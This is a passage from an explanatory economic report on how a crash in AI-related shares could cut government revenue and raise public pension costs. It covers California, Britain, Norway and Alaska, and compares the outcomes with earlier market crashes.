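The federal government lost a large amount of revenue too, but tax cuts and a recession make the effect of share prices harder to isolate. Treasury figures show how much of it came from capital gains:

| Year | Gains realised | Tax on those gains | All individual income tax (fiscal year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $644 billion | $127 billion | $1,004 billion |
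| 2001 | $349 billion | $66 billion | $994 billion |
| 2002 | $269 billion | $49 billion | $858 billion |
| 2003 | $323 billion | $51 billion | $794 billion |

In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, expected total federal revenue of about $2.24 trillion in fiscal year 2002. The government collected $1.85 trillion, a shortfall of more than $380 billion. Based on official estimates of their cost, new tax laws accounted for about a fifth of that shortfall and about a third of the larger one in 2003.

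The CBO divided the remainder between a weaker economy and what it calls technical factors, mainly a drop in the tax collected per dollar of national income. Most of the effect of share prices belongs in the technical part, because capital gains do not count as national income. The fall in tax on capital gains gives a rough minimum for that effect. Compared with 2000, this tax was $61 billion lower for 2001 and $78 billion lower for 2002, or 16 to 20 percent of the gap in fiscal year 2002. The true effect was larger, because income from share options and bonuses also collapsed, and tax statistics count that income as wages.

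Falling share prices reduced federal revenue in 2002 by at least about as much as the tax cuts did. The federal government could borrow to cover its shortfall, while California had to make up most of its own within a few years.

A similar drop followed the poor stock market of 2022. Federal income tax receipts fell by about 17 percent in the next fiscal year, though part of the fall came from the government letting most Californians pay months late because of storms.

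### How much California now depends on AI shares

California's income tax revenue has grown at twice its usual rate since 2023, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the November outlook from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. The office attributes this growth to investment gains and pay in shares among high-income people. The Nasdaq-100 has risen by more than 150 percent since late 2022.

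Governor Gavin Newsom's *May Revision* (2026) of the state budget raised expected revenue over three fiscal years by $16.5 billion compared with January, and $13.6 billion of that was income tax. By April, a spike in capital gains in 2025 had already brought in $11.9 billion more cash than expected. The Legislative Analyst's Office also raised its revenue forecast, and attributed the whole increase to income tax driven by enthusiasm about AI and the related rise in shares. These figures cover only the revenue that forecasters had not expected. The total that depends on AI shares must be larger, since the January forecast already included years of gains.

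New listings add to tax revenue because staff at unlisted companies often receive shares that become taxable pay only once the company is listed. Suppose Anthropic's staff in California were due 3 percent of the company. At the offer price those shares would be worth about $42 billion, and at an average rate of 12 percent the state would collect $5.1 billion. If the price had halved by the time staff received the shares, the state would collect about $2.5 billion. Revenue fell short in this way in 2012, when California had counted on almost $2 billion from Facebook's listing but the shares lost about 40 percent before staff received most of theirs.

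The state's forecasters disagree about how to budget for such revenue. Newsom's January budget assumed revenue of $248.3 billion, about $36 billion more than the Legislative Analyst's Office had forecast, according to CapRadio's *California's budget projections rely heavily on a continued AI boom* (2026). The gap arose mainly because the governor's forecast left out the risk of a fall in share prices, according to the office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Revenue that spring exceeded even the governor's forecast.

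That result does not show that the caution was a mistake, because a forecast that allows for a crash will look too low in every year without one. But caution may lead the state to cut services that it could have afforded.

In its November outlook, California's Legislative Analyst's Office again chose a middle course, with a main forecast lower than recent tax collections suggest but well above what a crash would leave. Under that forecast, the state would have a $2 billion deficit in 2027–28, its fifth in a row, and considerably larger deficits in the years after that. If share prices instead peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed during 2027, a scenario the office also modeled, annual deficits would exceed $30 billion and could reach $35 billion by 2028–29, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). The S&P 500 may already have peaked in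 October. LAist's *California budget analyst warns stock market crash poses risk of ballooning deficit* (2026) linked the office's warning to the slide in Nvidia's shares.

Only part of that $35 billion would come from the crash. A year earlier the same office had projected annual deficits of $35 billion from 2027–28 onwards, because spending was growing faster than revenue, according to CalChamber Alert's *Legislative Analyst Details State's Fiscal Outlook, Budget Problem* (2025). Since then, the rise in AI shares and some spending cuts have reduced the projected deficits. A crash would largely take California back to the problem it already had. The office implied this in May when it warned that AI revenue was hiding a lasting deficit, according to Webster's *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits* (2026).

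California has better rules for saving than it had in 2000. A 2014 ballot measure requires the state to put part of any unusually high capital gains revenue into a reserve or use it to pay off debt. Governor Newsom's January budget planned for total reserves of about $23 billion, including $14.4 billion in the main rainy-day fund. In May he also proposed the first deposit into a separate account for temporary surpluses, but that money would help pay for the 2027–28 budget rather than be saved for a crash.

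Reserves of $23 billion would not cover even one year of the crash scenario. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *2026-27 Budget* (2025) pointed out that while revenue was growing, the state used up most of its other ways of softening a deficit. The office now concludes that a crash would almost certainly force large, lasting cuts or tax increases within a couple of years.

### What Britain's forecasters expect

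Britain publishes unusually detailed estimates of how share prices affect tax revenue. Its official forecaster found that British shares in early 2026 were about 8 percent more expensive than it had assumed the previous November. The Office for Budget Responsibility's March *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) calculated that this would add £9 billion to public revenue in 2030–31 if the difference lasted. It also gave yearly averages for each source of revenue:

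| Source of revenue | Average yearly gain from shares 8 percent higher |
|---|---|
| Capital gains tax | £3.7 billion |
| Company profit tax, through life insurers | £1.1 billion |
| Returns on public pension funds' assets | £0.6 billion |
| Income tax collected through tax returns | £0.5 billion |
| Stamp duty on share purchases | £0.4 billion |
| Inheritance tax | £0.3 billion |

More than half of the gain comes from capital gains tax. The office assumes that a 1 percent rise in share prices increases the tax due on financial assets by 2.7 percent. By the formula above, this implies that gains make up about 37 percent of the value of the assets people sell. The estimate is less precise than it looks, because most of the financial assets on which Britons pay the tax are shares in unlisted companies, and the office has to assume that their value moves with the stock market.

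The best guide to a crash is a scenario in the Office for Budget Responsibility's November *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025). In it, British and foreign share prices fall by 35 percent in the fiscal year 2026–27 and are still 10 percent below the main forecast in 2030–31. British GDP is 0.6 percent lower than forecast in 2027–28, so the scenario includes the effects of both a weaker economy and lower share prices.

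Tax and other revenue is £27 billion lower in 2027–28, about 2 percent of the total, and £13 billion lower in 2029–30. Capital gains tax accounts for about half of the loss. The office expected only £21.8 billion from the tax in 2027–28, so the scenario implies that a 35 percent fall in share prices would cut that revenue by about 60 percent. The deficit on day-to-day spending is £26 billion larger in 2027–28 and £16 billion larger in 2029–30, when the government is also paying interest on what it has borrowed.

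In a milder version, foreign shares fall by 35 percent and British shares by 15 percent. This may be closer to what would happen in an AI crash, because British shares are not especially expensive compared with profits and Britain has few large AI companies. The deficit still grows by £15 billion at first, about 60 percent as much as in the harsher version.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the Budget, concentrated on energy prices. It included no new crash scenario and referred readers to the earlier work on shares. Under its updated rule of thumb, revenue in 2031–32 is £12 billion lower if shares are about 10 percent lower than forecast. The forecast was based on share prices in August, before the autumn fall.

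The government has promised that revenue will cover day-to-day spending by 2029–30, but its forecast margin for keeping that promise has shrunk from £22 billion to £15 billion in a year. The harsher scenario would cost £16 billion in 2029–30, just enough to break the promise. A crash in 2027–28 would do more damage than one in 2026–27, because share prices would have less time to recover before the target date.

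Forecasts of capital gains tax are often badly wrong even without a crash. In the last ten forecasts, the estimate for the year ahead missed by 24.5 percent on average, compared with 4.3 percent for all revenue. Receipts depend heavily on when a fairly small group of rich people choose to sell. They jumped by 78 percent in 2025–26, partly because investors had sold early to avoid an expected rise in the tax rate. A jump like that can easily hide the effect of share prices or be mistaken for it.

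Britain also collects capital gains tax with a delay. People who sell shares in the year to April 2027 mostly pay the tax in January 2028, so the fall in share prices in autumn 2026 will hardly affect this year's receipts.

### Who pays when a state must balance its budget

Britain and the US federal government can borrow during a crash and spread the cost over many years, but almost every American state has to balance its budget. California sold bonds to cover a deficit after the dot-com crash, but its constitution has barred this since 2004. Once its reserves run out, the state has to cut spending or raise taxes.

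California's schools would automatically absorb part of the loss, because the state constitution guarantees schools and community colleges a minimum amount of funding that rises and falls with tax collections. This minimum is usually around 40 percent of General Fund revenue. In 2025, for example, much of an $11 billion income tax windfall went to education and paying down debt, according to CalChamber Alert.

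The recession after 2008 shows who might bear the rest. In 2009 California raised its sales tax by one percentage point, put most state employees on three days of unpaid leave a month and cut health benefits for poor adults. The University of California raised student fees by 32 percent. The richest 1 percent of Californians usually pay 40 to 50 percent of the state's income tax, so most of the lost revenue had come from people with high incomes. The students and poor adults affected had paid little of it, and a sales tax takes a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's.

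A $30 billion deficit is about $760 for each of California's roughly 39 million residents. If the state closed it entirely through spending cuts and tax increases, the average family of four would lose about $3,000 a year in services or income. That is more than the $2,750 that a 64-year-old with $100,000 in a target-date fund would lose if shares in the eight largest AI-linked companies fell 35 percent and other shares held steady.

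Texas and Florida have no personal income tax, so a fall in AI shares would reduce their revenue mainly through lower consumer spending. A saver in Texas would lose as much from a 401(k) as one in California, but would be much less likely to face higher taxes or cuts in services. California's cuts would come when unemployment is high and more people need public health care and other help. The state may also have to pay more into its employees' pension funds in the same years.

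## How losses in public pension and state investment funds reach taxpayers

Like California, almost every American state and many cities have promised their employees defined-benefit pensions and hold shares to help pay for them. After a crash, taxpayers' yearly bill for these pensions rises over several years.

### How a plan works out the yearly bill

A public defined-benefit plan usually promises a percentage of final salary for each year of work. At 2 percent a year, a teacher who retires on $80,000 after 30 years gets $48,000 a year for life. Actuaries add up the pensions that workers and retirees have earned so far and convert them to a present value, the amount that would cover them all if the plan had it today and earned the return it expects. Then

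funded ratio = assets ÷ present value of promised pensions

How much a pension plan appears to owe depends heavily on the return it expects to earn, known as the assumed return. A payment of $1,000 due in 20 years counts as $258 today at 7 percent but $377 at 5 percent. American public plans assume 6.9 percent on average, down from 8.1 percent in 2001, according to Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026). Many economists think even 6.9 percent is too high for promises that governments can hardly break. A lower rate would make every plan look worse funded.

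Each year the government owes

contribution = cost of new promises + repayment of the shortfall

A government's yearly contribution to its employees' pension plan has two parts. The first pays for the pensions that employees earn that year, minus what they contribute themselves. The second pays off the plan's entire shortfall in installments with interest, like a mortgage.

Suppose a plan has $80 billion of assets against $100 billion of promises, and half the assets are in shares. If shares fall by 30 percent and the rest keeps its value, the plan loses $12 billion and its funded ratio drops from 80 to 68 percent. Repaying that loss over 20 years at 7 percent costs

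12 × 0.07 / (1 − 1.07⁻²⁰) = $1.13 billion a year

or nearly $23 billion in total. The interest is there because the missing $12 billion would have been earning a return. The plan had also counted on earning 7 percent that year, or $5.6 billion. Including those missed returns, it is $17.6 billion behind, and the extra bill is about $1.7 billion a year.

The government doesn't feel this at once, because most plans average their gains and losses, typically over five years. Leaving out the missed returns, the bill builds up like this:

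| Year after the fall | Loss counted so far | Extra yearly contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.4 billion | $0.23 billion |
| 2 | $4.8 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 3 | $7.2 billion | $0.68 billion |
| 4 | $9.6 billion | $0.91 billion |
| 5 | $12 billion | $1.13 billion |

If shares regain the full loss in the second year, the plan averages that gain in too. The extra contribution stays at $0.23 billion through the fifth year and disappears in the sixth. If shares stay down, the government pays $2.3 billion less over the first four years than it would without averaging, and owes that money later with interest.

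### What happened after 2000 and 2008

In 2001 the average American public pension plan had roughly enough money to cover the benefits it had promised. By 2009, after two crashes, it had less than 80 percent of what it needed, even with asset values averaged over time. CalPERS, the country's largest public plan, which covers California's state employees and many local ones, fell from 101 percent funded in mid-2007 to 61 percent two years later.

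Part of the trouble began in the boom before the first crash. In 1999 CalPERS had well over 100 percent of what it needed to cover promised pensions, and the California Legislature used the surplus to justify increasing them, including for years that people had already worked. CalPERS still owed the higher pensions after falling share prices wiped out the surplus.

Government contributions to public pensions rose from 9.3 percent of payroll in 2001 to a record 31.8 percent in 2026, according to the Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies public pensions. For a teacher paid $80,000, that is about $25,400 a year. Of that, $7,500 pays for the pension the teacher is earning and about $17,900 repays old shortfalls.

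Crashes explain only part of the shortfall that had built up by 2024. The institute traced the causes of most of it, attributing 36 percent to changes in assumptions, 26 percent to poor investment returns and 21 percent to interest that contributions did not cover. The first two are hard to separate, because plans often lowered their assumed return after years of disappointing returns.

The institute also points out that the national shortfall, at $1.13 trillion, is only $210 billion smaller than in 2009. That comparison understates the recovery because consumer prices have risen by about half since then. In today's money, the 2009 shortfall would be around $2 trillion.

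Future employees bore part of the cost. After 2008, most states reduced the pensions that new staff could earn. This is the main reason promised benefits now grow by around 4 percent a year instead of 6 or 7, according to Randazzo in *The Same Bet, A Thousand Times*. A California teacher who retires at 60 with 25 years of service gets 50 percent of final pay if hired before 2013, but about 44 percent if hired later. Some states also froze the yearly increases that protect pensions from inflation. Direct cuts to pensions already being paid have been rare, but in Detroit's bankruptcy most retired city workers lost 4.5 percent of their pensions.

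The evidence on public services is thinner. Joe Nation of Stanford calculated in 2017 that pension contributions at a group of Californian governments had grown from about 4 to 11 percent of operating spending in 15 years. His figures don't show which services, such as libraries or police, would otherwise have received that money, or whether taxes would have been lower. Sarah Anzia of Berkeley compared several hundred cities and counties from 2005 to 2016 and found that rising pension costs tended to go with fewer public employees. Her evidence is better because all these places went through the same recession, but a city in decline may have both high pension costs and other reasons to cut staff.

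### How much public plans have in AI companies

State and local pension plans held $6.42 trillion at the end of June 2026 and were about 85 percent funded. Roughly a third of their money is in private equity, property, hedge funds and similar investments, and about a quarter is in bonds and other defensive assets. That leaves a little over 40 percent for listed shares.

Christensen and Myers (2026), in *State and local governments report $1.55 trillion in net pension liabilities*, put the shortfall over $400 billion higher than the Equable Institute does. Their figure is almost the same as the institute's own number for 2024, so the difference probably comes mostly from their use of older accounts. They put the shortfall in Illinois at $17,325 per resident, the highest of any state.

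Public pension plans hold between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, or 9 to 11 percent of their assets, according to an Equable analysis reported in *There is no escaping* (John, 2026). The look-through formula used for savers' accounts gives a similar figure, 10.7 percent. It multiplies the 43 percent of plan assets held in shares by the 52 percent of those shares that are in S&P 500 companies, and then by the 48 percent of the S&P 500 holdings that are in the technology sector plus Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

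The Magnificent Seven, including Apple and Tesla, make up 63 percent of the AI holdings. Some funds hold far more than the average, according to figures in Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. The last column of this table assumes that AI-related shares fall by 35 percent and nothing else changes.

| Fund | Share of assets in AI companies | Loss of assets |
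|---|---|---|
| Colorado PERA | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Minnesota SBI | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| New York City funds | 14.8% | 5.2% |
| Florida SBA | 11.1% | 3.9% |
| CalPERS | 10.4% | 3.6% |

The ranking partly reflects what funds disclose, because many hire outside managers, whose holdings don't appear in the fund's own filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. This may also explain why estimates of Nvidia holdings differ so much. Equable counted $47.3 billion of Nvidia shares, or 0.7 percent of all plan assets, while the Reason Foundation, a think tank, puts Nvidia at 2.5 percent of the average fund. Nvidia's index weight of nearly 8 percent in early November suggests the true share is between the two.

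The filings also leave out unlisted companies. Plans have $832 billion in private capital, and if a tenth of that were in AI companies and data centres, their exposure would rise by another 1.3 percentage points. Benham and MacLellan's *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question* warns that most plans that have checked their exposure looked only at listed shares, although AI also affects the value of their private loans, buildings and infrastructure. When staff at Los Angeles County's $94 billion fund included private equity, their estimates of its exposure ranged from 8 to 19 percent, according to Randazzo's *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*. Private holdings can also bring gains. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reported that some of the biggest public plans stood to profit from Anthropic.

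Private investments make a crash look milder at first in a plan's accounts. Managers estimate their value from models or recent deals, so the estimates may take months to reflect a fall in listed shares. The delay doesn't help taxpayers if the investments have lost value.

### The autumn fall and the plans' own tests

CalPERS reported 46 million Nvidia shares at the end of June. If it still held them all, they were worth about $11 billion at Nvidia's record close on 6 October and $5.8 billion on 20 November, John calculated. That loss of $5.2 billion would be only 0.8 percent of the fund. A fall that spread to its other shares would hurt CalPERS much more.

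If AI-related shares fell by 35 percent and other asset prices did not change, public pension plans nationwide would lose $200 billion to $250 billion, and their average funded ratio would drop from 85 to about 82 percent. Repaying the loss over 20 years at 7 percent would cost $19 billion to $23 billion a year. If all listed shares fell by 35 percent, the plans would lose about $970 billion and the funded ratio would drop to 72 percent. Repaying that loss on the same terms would cost about $90 billion a year, on top of payments towards earlier pension shortfalls, which were roughly $125 billion in 2025.

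Published tests of American plans are mostly milder than that. The 100 largest plans, tracked by the consulting firm Milliman, were 87.4 percent funded at the end of September, and a year with no investment return would take them to 83.4 percent, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Public Pension Funded Ratios Decline to 87.4% in September*. CalPERS estimated in its *Quarterly Chief Investment Officer Report* that it had a 39 percent chance of falling below 70 percent funded within five years. That estimate used data from June 2025, when the plan was 79 percent funded. The chance is presumably lower now, because the plan reached 85 percent a year later after a return of 14.8 percent (CalPERS, 2026).

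A small investment loss can greatly increase a pension plan's shortfall. In March 2026 the 100 plans in Milliman's index lost 3.5 percent, and their combined shortfall rose by 26 percent, from $884 billion to $1.117 trillion, according to Milliman's *Public Pension Funding Index April 2026* (2026). Two months later the plans were 89.1 percent funded, the highest level since the index began in 2016. Most plans close their books on 30 June, so the autumn fall in share prices will affect contributions only if prices are still low next summer.

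Florida's pension fund moved $3.4 billion from shares to bonds and similar investments because it had too much in a handful of AI companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Florida’s pension sells $3.4B of stocks over AI concentration fears*. The sale was small for a $233 billion fund. Even if every share it sold had been AI-related, its AI exposure would have fallen only from about 11 percent to just under 10 percent.

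### Norway's fund and its spending rule

Norway saves its oil and gas income in a state investment fund. The government made the first deposit, about 2 billion kroner, in 1996. By the end of 2025 the fund held 21.3 trillion kroner, or more than $2 trillion, about 70 percent of it in shares. The fund has no pension obligations, and the government uses it to pay for roughly a quarter of ordinary public spending.

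Under a 2001 rule, Norway's government should over time spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. Norway initially put this return at 4 percent of the fund's value and lowered it to 3 percent in 2017. Three percent of the fund's 21.3 trillion kroner is about 640 billion kroner a year. After a sharp change in the fund's value, the government can spread the adjustment in spending over several years, much as American pension plans average their losses.

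If half of the fund's shares are in S&P 500 companies, the eight largest AI-linked companies make up about 10 percent of the fund (0.70 × 0.50 × 0.29). IPE reported that technology shares contributed a good deal to the fund's 15.1 percent return in 2025. Large American technology shares caused its 1.9 percent loss in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's government pension fund, has published the most detailed test of an AI-led crash. *Stress testing* describes a scenario in which AI spending fails to raise productivity, so investors expect lower profits and demand a higher return for owning shares. The loss then spreads through weaker consumer spending and trouble in lending markets. In the scenario, central banks cut interest rates, which raises the value of the fund's bonds.

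| Part of the fund | Change in value | Billions of kroner |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | +10% | +582 |
| Property and other real assets | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund | −35% | −7,439 |

At 3 percent, the government could eventually spend 223 billion kroner a year less, or about 40,000 kroner ($4,300) for each resident. The manager chose this severe scenario for the damage it would do and considers it unlikely. A repeat of the 2008 crash would reduce the current portfolio's value by about 30 percent, and a repeat of the worst nine months of 2002 would reduce it by only 12.5 percent. DW quotes an analyst who puts the loss from an AI correction at 18 percent, a figure that probably comes from an earlier, milder version of the test. The krone has also tended to weaken in crises, which would make the loss smaller in kroner.

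The bond gains in the test depend on interest rates falling. A repeat of 2022, when shares and bonds fell together, would cost the fund about 20 percent of its value.

Alaska's oil fund held $91.6 billion in April 2026, including $31 billion in listed shares, according to APFC's *Monthly Performance Report* (2026). Each year the state can withdraw 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. This money provides a large part of the state budget and pays a yearly dividend to residents. A 35 percent fall in listed shares would cost the fund $10.9 billion. The yearly withdrawal would shrink by about $110 million at first and by $540 million after five years, or roughly $730 per resident. The state constitution bars the state from spending the fund's principal, so a few bad years could use up the money Alaska may spend while tens of billions remained in the fund.

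### Why Social Security is different

Social Security owns no shares, so a stock market crash can't reduce its assets. It pays pensions mainly from a 12.4 percent tax on current wages. When the tax raised more than the pensions cost, Social Security lent the surplus to the US Treasury, as the law requires. Official projections show this reserve running out in the early 2030s because the population is ageing.

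A crash could still reduce Social Security's revenue through job losses, because people who are out of work pay no payroll tax. If technology workers lost their share awards, payroll tax revenue would fall less than income tax revenue, because the payroll tax applies only to the first $184,500 of pay in 2026. New Social Security pensions also depend on average wages in the year a worker turns 60. Average wages fell by 1.5 percent in 2009, so people who turned 60 that year have slightly smaller pensions for life.

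Many public employees are not covered by Social Security in their jobs. Teachers in California, Texas and Illinois, for example, generally don't pay into it or earn a pension from it for that work, so they depend much more on the state plan.

Britain pays the pensions of nurses and most teachers from current contributions and taxes, but local government workers belong to funds that own shares. Every three years, actuaries review how much councils must pay into these funds.

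### Can public funds wait for prices to recover?

Managers of public funds often argue that they can wait out a crash because they invest for decades. Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's fund, listed a long horizon among its core strengths in a speech to parliament, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (Tangen, 2026). There is good evidence that funds can wait out a crash. Norway's fund lost 23 percent in 2008 and gained 26 percent in 2009, and it kept buying shares throughout because oil money was still coming in. CalMatters (2025) reported that CalPERS had $508 billion at its low in April 2025 and about $558 billion by July, a recovery missed by anyone who sold in April.

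The average plan can probably pay pensions each month without selling many assets. The 100 plans Milliman tracks paid out about $8 billion more than they took in during September. At that rate they would use 1.6 percent of their assets in a year, and dividends and interest could cover most or all of that. The pressure has grown, though, because plans now have $15.40 in assets for each dollar of yearly benefits, down from $23.40 in 2001.

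Private investments can lead a pension plan to sell shares when prices are low. A plan that invests in a private equity fund promises money that the fund's manager can demand years later, possibly during a crash. In October 2008, CalPERS sold shares in a falling market partly to raise cash for such commitments.

The larger difficulty is that a pension shortfall grows over time, so a later return to the old share price isn't enough to close it. In the example, the plan has $68 billion instead of $80 billion after the crash. If it then earns its usual 7 percent a year, the $12 billion gap becomes $23.6 billion in ten years. To close the gap in that time without extra contributions, the plan would have to earn about 8.8 percent a year (ignoring pension payments).

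Pension plans can take many years to recover from losses, as they did after 2009. The S&P 500 more than quadrupled between its 2009 low and early 2020, yet the average public plan was only 71 percent funded in 2020. This was partly because plans lowered their assumed returns. Governments also paid less than their actuaries asked for, and the share they paid was lowest in 2010, after their tax revenue had collapsed. Plans recovered much faster after 2020, as their assets grew from $4.3 trillion to $6.4 trillion in six years, but the AI boom produced a good part of that growth.

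Unlike a pension plan, Norway can spend less without breaking a promise to particular people, but it may not want to in a recession, when tax revenue is down and more people need benefits. Tangen said a lost decade would be the "ultimate test of the fund model", according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*. Norway would then have to choose between cutting services and drawing down the fund while prices were low.

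A long investment horizon protects pensioners better than it protects taxpayers when a plan is reasonably well funded. It protects neither very well in a plan like Chicago's for municipal workers, which is 24.6 percent funded. A plan that held $25 billion against $100 billion of promised benefits and paid out $6.5 billion a year would have enough to cover less than four years of pensions. It would need new money from the city every year, including the years when the city could least afford it.

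## What earlier market crashes did to the wider economy

The estimates for spending, jobs, tax revenue and pensions each follow a single route from share prices to people. In a real crash, all these routes operate at once, alongside other problems in the economy. The table compares four large falls in the S&P 500. It leaves out early 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses and the index returned to a record high within six months.

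| | 1987 | 2000–02 | 2007–09 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 33.5% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 25.4% |
| Fall in household wealth, as a share of one year's disposable income | 18% | 63% | 132% | 102% |
| Unemployment | 6.2% to 5.5% | 4.0% to 6.0% | 4.6% to 9.6% | Stayed at 3.6% |
| Consumer spending after inflation | +4% | +4% | −2% | +3% |
| Household debt at the peak, relative to GDP | About 55% | About 70% | Almost 100% | About 75% |
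| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 7.5% to 6.5% | 6.5% to 1.25% | 5.25% to almost 0 | Almost 0 to about 4.5% |
| Years from the old record to a new one | 1.9 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

The index figures come from *Stock Market Historical Tables* (Yardeni, Abbott and Quintana, 2022), except for the recovery from 2022, which came after its publication. The wealth row shows the fall in the ratio of wealth to income, so rising incomes account for part of the change. Its source is *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Net Worth as a Percentage of Disposable Personal Income*, from FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The unemployment figures are yearly averages from FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* and, for 2022 and 2023, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024). The spending figures cover one year for 1987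 and 2022, and the 18 months after the start of the recession for the other two crashes.

The size of a fall in share prices is a poor guide to how the wider economy fares afterwards. Shares lost almost as much in 2000–02 as in 2007–09, but GDP dropped by only a quarter of a percent in the 2001 recession and by almost 4 percent in the later one, according to Moore and Palumbo's *The Finances of American Households in the Past Three Recessions* (2010). About 19 months after each recession began, employment was down by 1.5 percent in the first and 5 percent in the second.

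The fall in household wealth seems a better guide to unemployment in the earlier crashes than in 2022, when wealth, measured in years of income, fell by a full year and unemployment did not move. About half of that fall came from incomes rising with inflation. In dollars, households lost $7.9 trillion during 2022, roughly 5 percent of their wealth, according to FRED's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Net Worth, Change in Levels*. At its low point in early 2023, wealth was still higher relative to income than at any time before the pandemic, whereas in 2009 it was at its lowest since early 1997. People who had lost part of a very large recent gain had less reason to cut back on spending.

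The 2022 fall also had a different cause. The economy was overheating, and the Fed was raising interest rates at what the chart site Voronoi called a "historic pace" to bring down inflation. Higher rates pushed share prices down while employers were still short of staff.

### Why 1987 left so little trace

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones fell 508 points, more than a fifth of its value. By the time the market reached its low, individuals had lost nearly $800 billion, according to *The October ’87 Crash Ten Years Later* (Parry, 1997). Parry, then president of the San Francisco Fed, wrote that the loss had "nearly imperceptible effects on spending". GDP grew strongly over the following year.

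The Mercatus Center's *Lessons from 'Black Monday'* argues that share crashes don't cause recessions by making people poorer, because if they did, the 1987 crash should have been followed by at least a tiny slowdown. But at 2 to 3 cents per dollar lost, a loss of $800 billion would reduce yearly spending by $16 billion to $24 billion, or 0.5 to 0.8 percent of the roughly $3 trillion Americans spent that year. Spending grew by about 4 percent in 1988, and nobody can tell whether it would otherwise have grown by 4.7 percent. The Danish evidence also suggests that most of the response comes after the first few months, and by July 1989 the index was at a new record.

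Another explanation, according to Parry, is that share prices just after the crash were still higher than a year earlier, so someone who checked their account in October 1986 and again in November 1987 might not have noticed a loss. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Can the Stock Market Cause a Recession?* (2025) points out that shares also mattered to fewer families then. The crash of 1987 is therefore good evidence against a very large wealth effect, but not against one of 2 to 3 cents.

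The main danger in the 1987 crash was that the system for trading and paying for shares would fail. Specialist firms on the exchange had to buy shares that nobody else wanted, and they needed loans to pay for them within five business days. Investors who had bought shares with borrowed money also needed cash, because their lenders wanted more collateral. Banks hesitated to lend because they could not tell which borrowers were still solvent. By the morning of 20 October, even the clearinghouses, which guarantee that trades go through, were at risk of failing. If they had failed, sound companies might have gone under because the markets they relied on had stopped working.

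Before trading opened that day, the Fed announced that it was ready to supply the financial system with cash. Within weeks it lowered its interest rate by a percentage point. It also pressed banks to keep lending to securities firms, but left each lending decision to the banks. The panic passed, and by early 1989 the Fed had raised its rate to almost 10 percent to hold back inflation. Economists have since argued about whether the increase contributed to the 1990 recession.

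### What borrowed money adds

A family with $100,000 in an index fund and no debt loses $20,000 if prices fall by 20 percent. Another family buys a $100,000 home with $20,000 of savings and an $80,000 mortgage. If the home's price falls by 20 percent, the family's savings are wiped out and it still owes $80,000. It may stop buying almost anything else to keep up the payments. If it can't pay, the bank sells the home at a loss, which pushes down the prices of neighbouring homes.

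*Leveraged bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) uses data on 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2013. It defines a bubble as a period in which prices rose unusually far above their trend in that country and then fell by about 15 percent or more, after inflation, within three years. By this definition, 37 recessions since the Second World War followed a bubble in shares alone, and seven of them came with a financial crisis. Another 18 recessions followed bubbles in both shares and housing, and 11 of those came with a financial crisis.

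They then compared how GDP per person changed after 140 recessions, depending on the type of bubble and on whether bank lending in the preceding boom had grown faster or slower than that country's average. They took account of inflation, interest rates, investment and other conditions at the start of each recession. The table shows how much lower GDP per person was five years after a recession with a bubble than five years after one without.

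| Bubble before the recession | 1870–2013 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, slow growth in lending | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Shares, fast growth in lending | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Housing, slow growth in lending | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Housing, fast growth in lending | 8.5% | 7.5% |

After an ordinary postwar recession, GDP per person was about 8 percent above its old peak five years later. A housing bubble with fast lending cancelled nearly all of that growth. (The estimates leave out any harm that fast lending does by itself, so the full gap may be larger.)

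The postwar figures for shares are too small to distinguish from zero. They come from only 85 recessions, and the margin of error on the estimated 1.5 percent loss runs from a loss of about 5 percent to a gain of 2 percent. The data are therefore consistent with share bubbles doing little lasting damage or causing a loss of several percent.

It is also unclear whether debt makes a share crash worse. The paper concludes that it does, but the difference between 0.8 and 1.5 percent is well within the margin of error. In *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016), a shorter article that leaves out the years from 2007 on, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor found no significant difference between share bubbles with fast and slow growth in lending. The finding about housing is much firmer, probably because most people borrow to buy a home and few borrow to buy shares.

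Jordà and colleagues counted loans from banks and similar lenders, such as building societies, but not bonds or loans from private credit funds, which pay for much of the data-centre boom. An AI bubble financed by bonds could therefore look like one with slow lending in their data.

### What caused the recession of 2001

The dot-com crash is the closest precedent for a fall in AI shares, because it also ended a boom in technology investment. The recession of 2001 began in March and lasted eight months. Much of the fall in share prices came before the recession began, and prices lost about another quarter by September 2002, according to Moore and Palumbo.

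Official figures show that the downturn came from companies rather than households. Business investment fell from about 14.5 percent of GDP in 2000 to about 12.5 percent in 2002, which took roughly $200 billion a year out of demand. Companies also ran down their stocks of unsold goods. But consumer spending rose 4 percent in the 18 months after the recession began, and home building held up.

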